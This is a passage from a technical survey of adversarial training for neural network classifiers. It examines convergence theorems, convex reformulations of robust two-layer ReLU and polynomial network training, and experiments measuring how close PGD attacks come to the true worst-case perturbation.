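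$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in S}\,(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\delta\cdot g .$$

This is how much the loss could still rise within the perturbation box if it were linear with gradient g. It is zero exactly at the attack's stationary points.

A concave loss never rises above its tangent, so its maximum is at most c(δ) higher than the loss at δ. Without concavity, this bound is not guaranteed. In the earlier one-dimensional example with three kinds of end point, δ = −0.25 lies on the flat part, where the loss is zero, yet it has the best possible value, c = 0. The point δ = −0.9 is a real adversarial example with a loss of 0.8, but it has a worse value, c = 0.2.

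FOSC can still detect attacks that stopped too early. Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained 8-layer CIFAR-10 network with 10 steps of PGD and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC value. As FOSC decreased across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly.

### From the attack's error to the training error

Wang and colleagues then prove a bound for training in which every attack reaches a FOSC value of at most τ:

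$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla\rho(\theta_t)\rVert^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2K^2\tau}{\mu}.$$

Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradient from random batches, Δ is the initial robust loss minus its minimum, and L is a smoothness constant. K limits how fast the gradient with respect to the parameters can change as the input moves. The first term shrinks with more training steps, but the second depends on the attack, and more steps don't reduce it.

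The constant μ comes from the main assumption, that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout each perturbation box. That is, along any line through the box, the loss curves downwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative −μ. The loss then has only one maximiser in the box, and an attack with a FOSC value of τ must end within √(τ/μ) of it. The error in the training gradient is therefore at most K√(τ/μ), and its square gives the second term of the bound.

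Even under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient of the robust loss becomes small on average, so the loss itself may remain large. Wang and colleagues therefore claim more than the theorem proves when they remark that the algorithm "can find a robust model" for small τ.

The concavity assumption is false for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's scores are linear functions of the input, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. The loss is therefore convex in the input within each linear region, so it cannot be strongly concave there. Any downward curvature must come from the kinks between regions.

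Wang and colleagues justify the concavity assumption by citing Sinha and colleagues' work on distributionally robust optimisation. For losses that are smooth enough, that work makes the inner problem concave by subtracting a large multiple of the squared distance from the original input. The usual inner problem over a perturbation box has no such term. Mądry and colleagues found separate maxima with lower loss between them, which also counts against the assumption.

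### Weak attacks early in training

The bound improves as attacks become more accurate (smaller τ), but weaker attacks early in training can make the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by replacing PGD with FGSM, a much weaker attack, for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The resulting network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. PGD also converged better late in training. More than 35% of adversarial examples had FOSC values below 0.1, compared with less than 30% when PGD was used from the start.

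They turned this into a "dynamic" schedule that sets a target FOSC value for each epoch. On CIFAR-10, the target starts at 0.5, falls linearly to zero at epoch 100, and stays there until epoch 120. PGD runs for up to 10 steps on each image but stops as soon as it meets the target, so attacks are weak at first and become more accurate. The table gives accuracy for a small 8-layer network and for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that uses PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss.

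| Network and training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer, PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8-layer, dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide, dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

Under the stronger attack on each network, the schedule raises accuracy by 0.9 points for the small network and 1.5 for the wide one. The small network's accuracy without an attack rose by almost 6 points, so part of its gain may come from better ordinary classification. That explanation doesn't fit the wide network, whose accuracy without an attack fell.

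Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples early in training may prevent the network from learning useful features. Their theorem cannot explain this effect, since it bounds the gradient on the training set and doesn't distinguish between stationary points. The early attacks could determine which stationary point the network approaches during training, or how well it performs on new images.

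### Two-layer networks on linearly separable data

Mianjy and Arora analyse both the attack and the training, without requiring a particular network width or initialization. Their networks have one hidden layer of "leaky" ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a slope a between 0 and 1. Some linear classifier separates the two classes of data by a margin γ, and the adversary may move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to r, with r < γ. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier could therefore solve the problem robustly, but it wasn't known whether adversarial training of a non-linear network would.

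The attack maximises a "reflected" loss instead of cross-entropy. Let z be the margin, the score multiplied by the label ±1, so that z is negative when the network is wrong. Cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−z)), is an upper bound on the error count apart from a constant factor, while the reflected loss, −log(1 + eᶻ), is a lower bound. Both losses rise as z falls, so they have the same maximisers, but their gradients differ in size. At z = 10, where the network is confident and correct, the slope with respect to z has a magnitude of about 0.00005 for cross-entropy and almost 1 for the reflected loss.

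This matters if the attack's steps are proportional to the gradient, but not if the attack uses only the gradient's sign. Mianjy and Arora's experiments on the digits 0 and 1 are consistent with this. Against an ordinarily trained network, a PGD attack with a per-pixel limit produced an error rate of 3.3% with cross-entropy and 28.6% with the reflected loss. The basic iterative method, which uses only the gradient's sign, produced 28.6% with either loss. On CIFAR-10, training with a multi-class version of the reflected loss made almost no difference: with ε = 8/255 and 16 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 48.9% for the usual loss.

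The guarantee for the outer problem holds for any attack. Every perturbed input stays on the correct side of the best linear classifier by at least γ − r, so each update moves the weights towards a robust solution. After at most order 1/((γ − r)²a²τ²) updates, training reaches a set of weights whose expected loss slope at the attacked inputs is at most τ. The loss slope is at least one half at any misclassified input, so if the attack were perfect, the robust error rate on new data would be at most 2τ.

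The guarantee for an actual PGD attack is much weaker. Under the theorem, with hidden weights scaled to length 1, an input counts as vulnerable only if some perturbation pushes its margin below −2(1 − a)B, where a is the slope and B is the proof's bound on how much an allowed perturbation can change the score. For every slope below one half, this threshold is below −B. For a = 0.1, it is −1.8B. A correctly classified input has a margin of at least zero, and no allowed perturbation can lower it by more than B, so it never counts as vulnerable, however easy it is to attack.

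Mianjy and Arora point out that shrinking the fixed output weights can make the threshold arbitrarily small. This shrinks all the scores, and B, by the same factor, so it makes no real difference. The restriction weakens as a approaches 1. At a = 1, the network is linear, the threshold is zero, and the theorem fully guarantees robustness on new data.

### Margins with and without an adversary

Some of the best evidence for adversarial training comes from comparing it with ordinary training. Without an adversary, gradient descent on a linear classifier with logistic loss still converges to the classifier with the largest margin, but it can do so extremely slowly. Charles and colleagues give an example with a single data point at (1, 0) and starting weights (0, c). Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight because the data point's second coordinate is zero, so it can improve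 the margin only by increasing the first weight, which grows about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

With c = 10 and a step size of 1, reaching a margin of 0.9 takes more than 900 million steps, while adversarial training with perturbations of length 0.9 takes 13 steps. The attack moves the data point against the current weights, so each update also shrinks the useless second weight. Charles and colleagues proved a polynomial bound that holds when the weights start at zero and the steps are suitably small, so a speedup like this is not limited to this example.

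Gradient descent can be just as slow in a non-linear network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study two ReLU units trained on the points −1 and 1, which belong to different classes. The most robust decision boundary is at zero. For almost every initialization, once both points are correctly classified, the boundary's distance from zero shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. If the distance is 0.1 after a million steps, it will be about 0.05 after a trillion. They don't analyse adversarial training.

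In other cases, training longer doesn't help. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. They prove that there is a network whose predictions on the training set can only be changed by perturbations of order √d. But if ordinary training with infinitely small steps reaches zero loss, it approaches a network that much smaller perturbations can fool. With about d examples, a single perturbation whose length doesn't grow with d can, up to its sign, fool the network on every training example.

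The simplest case has d inputs, split evenly between two classes, each with a single non-zero coordinate of √d. One network gives each input its own hidden unit with an offset of −1, so the other units stay off until the input moves by √d/2. A second network uses weights half as large and no offsets. It gives the same outputs on the training data, but every unit is on the verge of switching on. A perturbation of length 2√2 activates enough of them to flip the prediction. With 10,000 inputs, the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50, while the second fails at 2.8. Ordinary training tends toward small weights, and therefore toward the second network in this case.

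The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, a condition MNIST doesn't meet, though they extend it to larger data sets in which few examples lie exactly at the margin. The theorem shows that training without an adversary can produce a non-robust network even when a more robust one exists, but it doesn't prove that adversarial training would find the more robust one.

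Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a result of that kind for artificial images made of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, and many contain a weak one that the adversary can cancel. They use a two-layer convolutional network with smoothed ReLU units, whose output grows with the cube of the input when the input is small. Suppose one patch has a feature of strength 4 and a hundred have features of strength 1. The cubes total 64 for the strong feature and 100 for the weak ones, so ordinary training mainly learns the weak ones. If the adversary can change each feature by 1, it can reduce the weak ones to zero but the strong one only to 3.

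Li and Li prove that adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones, even though the attack takes just one gradient step. Their result goes beyond those for linear models because the outer problem is non-convex. However, the proof relies heavily on assuming that each feature in the data lies along its own coordinate axis and that robust and non-robust features differ greatly in strength.

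### Exact attacks and the limits of a fixed step size

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, eliminates the attack's errors by studying models that depend on the input through a single linear expression, for which the inner problem has an exact solution. As the number of inputs grows, the robust loss during training follows a predictable curve, which Sabelli describes with differential equations.

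In adversarial training for least squares regression, no constant learning rate guarantees that each step brings the parameters closer to the robust solution. A small enough constant rate does guarantee this in ordinary least squares without label noise, because training can fit every example perfectly, after which all gradients are zero. The adversary can always create some error unless the weights are zero, so individual examples keep changing the parameters even at the best solution. The robust loss can still level off. Sabelli shows that when the dynamics converge, the limit is the solution of a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and that the learning rate affects the size of this penalty.

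*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that optimal robust classifiers and optimal attacks computed from a sample converge to those for the whole distribution as the sample grows, and it bounds the generalisation error. These results describe exact solutions of the minimax problem, so they don't show that a training algorithm will find those solutions.

### Which failures the theorems rule out

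The table compares the main guarantees for adversarial training with the four kinds of failure described at the start. Each entry applies only when the theorem's assumptions hold.

| Guarantee | Non-convergence | Suboptimal convergence | False robustness | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, very wide networks | Not ruled out: covers only the best step | Ruled out near the start if the attack is perfect | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
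| Wang, Ma and colleagues, concave inner problem | Partly: gradients become small on average | Not ruled out | Ruled out for accurate attacks, by the concavity assumption | Not ruled out |
| Mianjy and Arora, leaky ReLU networks | Not ruled out: covers only the best step | Ruled out if the attack is perfect | Ruled out only for large errors, and only if a is at least one half | Ruled out if the attack is perfect |
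| Charles and colleagues, linear classifiers with gradient updates | Ruled out for the loss | Ruled out | Ruled out: the attack is exact | Not ruled out |

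## Controlled comparisons with a convex problem that can be solved globally

If PGD adversarial training fails to find robust networks because the problem is non-convex, a method that always finds the best network should do better on the same data. Such a method nearly exists for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, because ordinary training of these networks is equivalent to a convex problem, and a robust version of that problem comes close to the minimax problem. Comparing the solution of the robust convex problem with a PGD-trained network is a direct test of how much robustness gradient training loses by not finding the best network.

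### Ordinary training as a convex problem

The reformulation comes from Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*. Let X be a matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, with an extra column of ones if the hidden units have offsets. Write (z)₊ for max(0, z). A network with m hidden units has hidden weights uⱼ and output weights αⱼ, and training minimises

$$\ell\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m (Xu_j)_+\alpha_j,\ y\Big)+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\lVert u_j\rVert_2^2+\alpha_j^2\big).$$

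The loss ℓ is a convex function of the network's outputs, such as squared loss or hinge loss. The second term, weight decay, penalises large weights. The problem is non-convex in the weights because of the ReLU units and because each αⱼ multiplies a uⱼ. Pilanci and Ergen remove both sources of non-convexity.

On a training set of n inputs, a ReLU unit's activation pattern is the list of inputs it passes on rather than blocks. If D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active input and a 0 for every inactive one, then (Xu)₊ = DXu, which is linear in u as long as u keeps the same pattern. Most lists cannot occur. With five points on a line, for example, a unit with an offset is active on one side of a switching point, so only 10 of the 32 possible lists are activation patterns. If X has rank r, there are at most 2r(e(n − 1)/r)ʳ patterns.

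The product of weights is easier to handle. If a unit's output weight α is positive, the network's output depends only on v = αu. For a given v, the weight decay (‖u‖² + α²)/2 is smallest when ‖u‖ = α, and it then equals ‖v‖. Pilanci and Ergen therefore give every pattern Dᵢ one vector vᵢ for positive output weights and one vector wᵢ for negative ones, and solve

$$\min_{v,w}\ \ell\Big(\sum_i D_iX(v_i-w_i),\ y\Big)+\beta\sum_i\big(\lVert v_i\rVert_2+\lVert w_i\rVert_2\big)$$

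$$\text{subject to}\quad (2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge 0,\quad (2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge 0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The matrix 2Dᵢ − I has a 1 for each active input and a −1 for each inactive one, so the constraints keep vᵢ and wᵢ in their assigned pattern. The program is convex because the outputs and constraints are linear in the variables and the penalties are norms.

Pilanci and Ergen proved that this program has the same minimum as the original training problem if the hidden layer is wide enough, and n + 1 units always suffice. The solution also gives the network's weights. Each nonzero vᵢ becomes a unit with hidden weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and output weight √‖vᵢ‖, and each nonzero wᵢ becomes a unit of the same form with a negative output weight. For example, v = (3, 4) has length 5, so it gives hidden weights of about (1.34, 1.79) and an output weight of about 2.24.

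Training the V network was non-convex because its two units could be swapped. They cannot be swapped here, because each vector belongs to a particular pattern and the two units have different patterns.

To test how far gradient training falls short of the global minimum, Pilanci and Ergen took the points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, and ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ten times at each of three widths. With 8 hidden units, SGD got stuck at local minima. As the width increased to 15 and then 50 units, more runs reached the global minimum. Non-convexity can therefore hurt training even without an adversary, though it did so less often in wider networks.

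### Adding the adversary

Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, extended the convex program to perturbation boxes. But the program describes the network correctly only where every unit keeps its assigned activation pattern. If an attack switches a unit on or off, the network's true loss can be high while the program's loss stays low.

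Bai and colleagues prevent this by requiring every unit to keep its pattern throughout every box. Moving each coordinate of an input x by up to ε changes x·v by at most ε‖v‖₁, so the requirement is

$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ \ge\ \varepsilon\lVert v_i\rVert_1,\qquad (2D_i-I)Xw_i\ \ge\ \varepsilon\lVert w_i\rVert_1,$$

where each entry on the left must be at least as large as the number on the right. Geometrically, the hyperplane on which a unit switches must not cut through any training example's box.

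The network is then linear within each box. Around the input xₖ, its weights are

$$\theta_k=\sum_i d_{ik}(v_i-w_i),$$

where dᵢₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of Dᵢ. The sign step therefore finds the worst perturbation exactly, as it does for logistic regression, and lowers the margin by ε‖θₖ‖₁. For hinge loss with labels yₖ = ±1, the final program is

$$\min_{v,w}\ \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\max\big(0,\ 1-y_k\,x_k\cdot\theta_k+\varepsilon\lVert\theta_k\rVert_1\big)+\beta\sum_i\big(\lVert v_i\rVert_2+\lVert w_i\rVert_2\big)$$

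subject to the constraints above. The inner maximisation has disappeared, and what remains is convex. A standard solver can find its global minimum, and the answer does not depend on a learning rate or a lucky starting point. Bai and colleagues derived a similar program for squared loss, and Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, added one for binary cross-entropy.

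### The program excludes some robust networks

For any network that satisfies the constraints, the program's objective equals the true robust loss plus the weight penalty. But many networks don't satisfy them, so the program's minimum is only an upper bound on the minimum of the minimax problem.

The V network is one of those excluded. Its units switch at x₁ = 1, which runs through the middle of the B box. The program does allow a similar network whose units switch in the gaps between boxes, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1.5:

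$$s(x_1,x_2)=x_2-0.05-2\max(0,\,x_1-1.5)-2\max(0,\,0.5-x_1).$$

(A unit that is active on all three boxes can supply the x₂ term.) The boundary now has a flat bottom instead of a point. The worst-case score is 0.15 for class B and −0.15 for class A, the same as for the V, but the arms must be twice as steep to reach it. The constraint therefore requires larger weights, which raise the penalty. This increase disappears as ε approaches zero, because the constraints become the ordinary ones. When the boxes are large or crowded, few hyperplanes fit between them, and the increase can be substantial.

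Suppose PGD training and the convex method train networks of the same width with the same penalty. If the convex method reaches a lower robust objective, PGD training has missed the optimum. If PGD training reaches the lower objective, it may still have missed the optimum, because the best network could be one that the convex program excludes.

### Sampling the patterns

The full program is far too large for images. With 600 images of 147 numbers each, the bound on the number of patterns is about 10¹⁵⁶. Bai and colleagues therefore sample the patterns at random. They draw a random vector a, record which training inputs have a·x ≥ 0, and repeat this with copies of the data in which every coordinate has moved up or down by ε at random. Once they have enough distinct patterns, they solve the program with those alone. Leaving patterns out cannot lower the minimum, so the result is still an upper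 bound.

Their 2022 theorem implies that, for 600 examples, sampling about 12,000 patterns gives 90% confidence that one more random pattern would have at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss. Their image experiment used 36 patterns. The theorem doesn't directly bound the distance to the full program's minimum, since a useful pattern might be too rare for random sampling to find. Small samples can still work well. In an ordinary training problem with 40 points in two dimensions, using more than 128 patterns barely lowered the loss.

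In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) note that the solutions from these methods depend heavily on the sampled patterns and can be much worse than those of SGD. They add that the program of Bai and colleagues does not guarantee an improvement over SGD. Their own method takes the patterns from a network already trained with SGD or PGD adversarial training. That network is then one of the candidates, so the convex solution cannot have a higher objective value than that network.

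They use this to improve regression networks with 100 hidden units, but their objective penalises a bound on how fast the output can change with the input, rather than the loss under attack. A cleaner test of PGD adversarial training would apply the same idea, starting from the PGD-trained network and measuring how far a convex solver can lower its robust loss. However, some of the network's units may switch on or off inside a perturbation box, and the robust constraints would then exclude the PGD-trained network itself.

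### Decision boundaries in two dimensions

Bai and colleagues first tested convex adversarial training on small problems that could be plotted. They placed 15 random points with random labels on a line and set ε = 0.03, which gave each point a box of allowed perturbations. Where boxes of opposite classes conflicted, the method misclassified a point instead of splitting its box. They then placed 34 random points in a square with coordinates from −2 to 2, set ε = 0.08 and sampled 360 ReLU activation patterns. Ordinary convex training separated the points, but its decision boundary cut through some of the boxes. Convex adversarial training separated all the boxes.

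The 2021 drawings compare only the two convex methods. The 2022 paper adds networks trained by gradient descent, with and without PGD attacks, at four strengths β of the weight penalty. At β = 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, convex adversarial training separated every box. PGD adversarial training separated most of them, but at all three strengths its boundary cut through a box near (1, −1). At β = 10⁻², the penalty smoothed both boundaries, and neither method fitted the boxes well.

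The box near (1, −1) is an example of suboptimal convergence, since the convex solution shows that a two-layer network can separate all the boxes. Bai and colleagues think non-convexity is the likely cause, but the result has several possible explanations. The attack may never have reached the part of the box on the wrong side of the boundary, so training had nothing to correct. Or the attack may have reached it, but the parameter updates may have failed to move the boundary, or training may have stopped too early. In two dimensions, one could distinguish these by replacing the PGD attack with a fine grid search over each box. If the boundary still cut the box after long training, the cause would be the outer minimisation.

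### Birds, ships and mammograms

Bai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell birds from ships, using 600 CIFAR-10 images, each reduced to 147 numbers. They set ε = 10, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, and β = 10⁻⁴. The 36 patterns give a network of at most 72 hidden units. The table shows averages over seven runs.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Training objective |
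|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, ordinary | 79.56% | 47.09% | 45.60% | 0.315 |
| Gradient descent, FGSM | 75.30% | 61.03% | 60.99% | 0.837 |
| Gradient descent, PGD | 76.56% | 62.48% | 62.44% | 0.822 |
| Convex, ordinary | 81.01% | 0.49% | 0.36% | 0.007 |
| Convex, adversarial | 78.36% | 66.95% | 66.81% | 0.651 |

Convex adversarial training beat PGD adversarial training by 4.4 points under the PGD attack and by 1.8 points without an attack. The objectives are more informative than these differences. An attack can only underestimate the robust loss, so the true objective of the PGD-trained networks is at least 0.822. The convex method's value of 0.651 is exact for its network. If the networks had the same width, PGD training therefore ended at least 0.17 above the lowest achievable value. A weakness in the convex program can't explain this gap, because a better program could only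 widen it.

In the fourth row, the convex method minimised the ordinary loss almost perfectly, but an attack fooled the resulting network on more than 99% of test images. Gradient descent minimised the same loss much less well, yet its network still classified 46% of them correctly under attack.

The second data set, Mammographic Masses, has only five features per case. Bai and colleagues trained on 581 cases with ε = 0.12, after rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, and sampled 120 patterns. These are averages over 20 runs:

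| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Training objective | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, PGD | 81.35% | 75.82% | 74.00% | 0.696 | 143 s |
| Convex, adversarial | 80.00% | 75.72% | 75.68% | 0.966 | 38 s |

Here PGD training reached a lower objective than the convex method, probably because 581 boxes in five dimensions leave little room for hyperplanes to pass between them. The result therefore doesn't show whether PGD training found the optimum. The convex method was nearly four times faster and, despite its higher objective, 1.7 points more accurate under the PGD attack.

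A lower training objective doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on new data, so the 4.4-point advantage on birds and ships doesn't follow automatically from the lower objective. Finding the global minimum can even make a classifier worse on new data, as the larger experiments in the 2022 paper show, though they involve no adversary. On 11,809 images of the digits 2 and 8, a general-purpose convex solver reduced the training loss to 1.1, but its network classified only 71.0% of test images correctly. Gradient descent stopped at a loss of 422 and got 98.9% right. A faster convex algorithm, which Bai and colleagues stopped after ten iterations, had a loss of 223 and also got 98.9% right.

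### How much of the gap comes from non-convexity

The birds-and-ships experiment shows that one implementation of PGD training missed the optimum. It is less clear that non-convexity was the reason, because gradient descent also did badly without an adversary. Its ordinary training objective was 0.315, compared with 0.007 for the convex method, which is a larger gap than the 0.17 in adversarial training. A network with 72 hidden units and 147 inputs has more than 10,000 weights, which should be plenty for fitting 600 images. Bai and colleagues modified a small public code repository called "simple-neural-networks" for their gradient-based training. A better optimiser or longer training might have closed much of the gap in both cases.

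The figures Bai and colleagues report for PGD training on CIFAR-10 don't support their claim that gradient training is very sensitive to its starting point. Accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of 0.20 points over the seven runs, less than half the 0.49 points of the convex method, which varies because it samples patterns at random. The objective ended near 0.82 in all seven runs and varied by only 0.004. (Training on FGSM examples was much less stable, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.) One would expect more scatter if training were falling into local minima of very different quality. The similar results look more like the effect of something the runs share, such as the learning rate or the length of training. The runs could also have reached different local minima of similar height, as the attacks in the 784-coordinate example did.

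The attack was also nonstandard. It took 40 steps of ε/30 and always started from the unperturbed input, which can make a network look more robust than it is. The formula in both papers evaluates the gradient at the unperturbed input on every step, which would make PGD identical to FGSM. The accuracies under the two attacks differ slightly, so the code presumably recomputed the gradient at each step.

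The convex method removes both the errors of the attack and those of the parameter updates, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to the gap. In the table, replacing FGSM with PGD lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks by only 0.04 points, so 40 small steps found almost no errors that one large step had missed. This would be expected if the network were nearly linear over most boxes. The inner problem would then have been easy, and the parameter updates would be the more likely source of the gap. But both attacks start from the same point, so they could also be missing the same errors. Exact verification by integer programming could settle the question for networks this small.

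Two further baselines in the 2022 paper show that replacing the attack with a guaranteed bound is not enough to improve robustness. Both use a convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the inner maximum, then train the network on that bound, so the outer problem remains non-convex. Accuracy under PGD was 58.65% with a linear programming relaxation and 40.45% with a semidefinite relaxation, compared with 62.44% for PGD training. Bai and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to loose and unstable relaxations.

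The small size of the networks also limits the conclusion. SGD got stuck less often in the wider networks of Pilanci and Ergen, and networks trained adversarially on full image collections have far more than 72 hidden units. They also have many layers, and this robust program has no direct counterpart for such networks. The gap on birds and ships could therefore be much smaller in them or have different causes.

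### An exact program for polynomial networks

With a different activation function, the robust program can match the minimax problem exactly. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) replaces the ReLU with the polynomial 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47, which roughly follows its shape. The score f of a two-layer network is then a quadratic function of the input. For each input, the task is to find the lowest margin wᵢ that the adversary can reach by moving the input a Euclidean distance of up to r.

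Minimising a quadratic function over a ball is not a convex problem in general, but a classical result called the S-procedure solves it exactly. The margin stays at or above wᵢ throughout the ball if and only if some number λᵢ ≥ 0 satisfies

$$y_i f(x_i+\Delta)-w_i\ \ge\ \lambda_i\,(r^2-\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2)\qquad\text{for every }\Delta.$$

Inside the ball the right-hand side is at least zero, so the margin is at least wᵢ. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that a suitable λᵢ exists whenever the margin is at least wᵢ throughout the ball. Both sides are quadratic in Δ, so the inequality holds everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This condition is convex in wᵢ, λᵢ and the coefficients of f together, so a solver can optimise the network and its worst-case margins at once.

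Kuelbs and colleagues proved that the resulting program has the same minimum as the minimax problem, provided the network has enough hidden units. For d inputs, 2(d + 1) units always suffice. Unlike the ReLU program, this one covers every network of its kind. However, these networks are more limited, because their decision boundaries can only be quadratic surfaces.

This would be an ideal setting for testing PGD training. One could train the same polynomial network with PGD attacks, compare its objective with the known minimum, and use the S-procedure to measure how often the attack misses the worst input. Kuelbs and colleagues instead compared the robust program with ordinary convex training. They attacked both networks with FGSM, which limits the change to each coordinate, although the robust program was designed for a limit on the change's Euclidean norm.

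| Data set and training | No attack | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 99.3% | 86.4% (ε = 0.5) | 15.0% (ε = 0.9) |
| Breast cancer, robust | 99.3% | 86.4% (ε = 0.5) | 76.4% (ε = 0.9) |
| Ionosphere, ordinary | 83.1% | 76.1% (ε = 0.05) | 52.1% (ε = 0.25) |
| Ionosphere, robust | 80.3% | 76.1% (ε = 0.05) | 64.8% (ε = 0.25) |

The robust objective helps against strong attacks. Because a solver found the global minimum for both networks, the table cannot show how much global optimisation contributes. Kuelbs and colleagues also computed the exact distance from test inputs to the decision boundary for the breast cancer data. The average distance grew as they raised r to about 1.5, while accuracy without an attack stayed above 99%. Beyond r = 2.3, the balls around examples of different classes overlapped so much that the network assigned every input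 to the larger class.

They then used both robust programs to retrain only the last two layers of a ResNet-18, a full-sized image network already trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They retrained these layers on either all the training images or a random 1% of them. For comparison, they trained the same architecture with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

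| Network | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 92.8% | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| Robust ReLU layers, all images | 92.0% | 67.6% | 40.1% |
| Robust ReLU layers, 1% of images | 93.5% | 38.9% | 16.8% |
| Robust polynomial layers, 1% of images | 93.4% | 55.8% | 30.8% |

Retraining two layers more than doubled accuracy at ε = 8/255, and about 500 images were enough to get most of that improvement with polynomial layers. Kuelbs and colleagues trained the layers with Adam, a standard gradient method, and replaced the constraints for the ReLU layers with penalties, so these networks are not globally optimal. The robust programs protect against changes to the features that enter the last two layers, but they give little information about how far a change in the pixels can move those features.

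The accuracies are probably too high. Strong attacks at ε = 8/255 usually reduce an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to almost zero, but this network kept 17%, so the attack was probably weak. Retrained layers can also make gradients less useful to an attack without making the network more robust, as overconfidence did in Raina and colleagues' text classifiers. Sharpness-aware minimisation does not train on perturbed inputs, so beating it doesn't show how these layers would compare with PGD adversarial training.

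## Measurements of how close projected gradient attacks come to the true worst case

The hardness theorems don't establish how often PGD misses the worst input on a trained network. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close enough in practice, and their main evidence came from restarting the attack many times.

### A hundred thousand restarts

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested projected gradient descent (PGD) on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, PGD ran from 100,000 random points in the perturbation box until the loss stopped rising, on both an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. In every case the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers.

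The runs found many different peaks in the loss, in directions almost at right angles to each other. Even in the dips between these peaks, the loss was well above that at a random point.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, which assumes an adversary with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, but argued that these would be hard to find with gradient methods.

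The restarts do show that more restarts would be nearly useless on these ten images. If more than 0.003% of the box led to a higher maximum, 100,000 runs would have found it with at least 95% probability. But in a box with hundreds of dimensions, the starting points that lead to a higher maximum could fill a much smaller share of the space. Suppose a run reaches the highest peak only if it starts in the correct half of the range in 20 of an MNIST image's 784 coordinates. About one start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 restarts would miss the peak 91% of the time. The clustering therefore doesn't establish how high the true maximum is, as the 784-coordinate ReLU example also showed.

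### Longer and different attacks

A second test is to strengthen the attack and see whether accuracy falls. Mądry and colleagues ran this test on their adversarially trained networks, with the same ε as in training.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
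| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, the attack used in training (40 steps from one start) fooled the network on 5.6% of the images, while the strongest attack fooled it on 9.5%. The training attack therefore missed at least 41% of the vulnerable images, those the network classifies correctly until an attack changes them. On CIFAR-10, the 7-step training attack missed at least 10%. Part of the reason may be that 7 steps, unlike the stronger attack's 20, are too few to cross the whole box of allowed perturbations.

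These results are compatible with the tight clusters of losses. With 40 steps, the extra restarts changed the outcome for 2.8% of MNIST images, and a random sample of five images would include none of these 87% of the time. Even a narrow spread of losses can also include both successful and failed attacks if it spans the threshold for an error.

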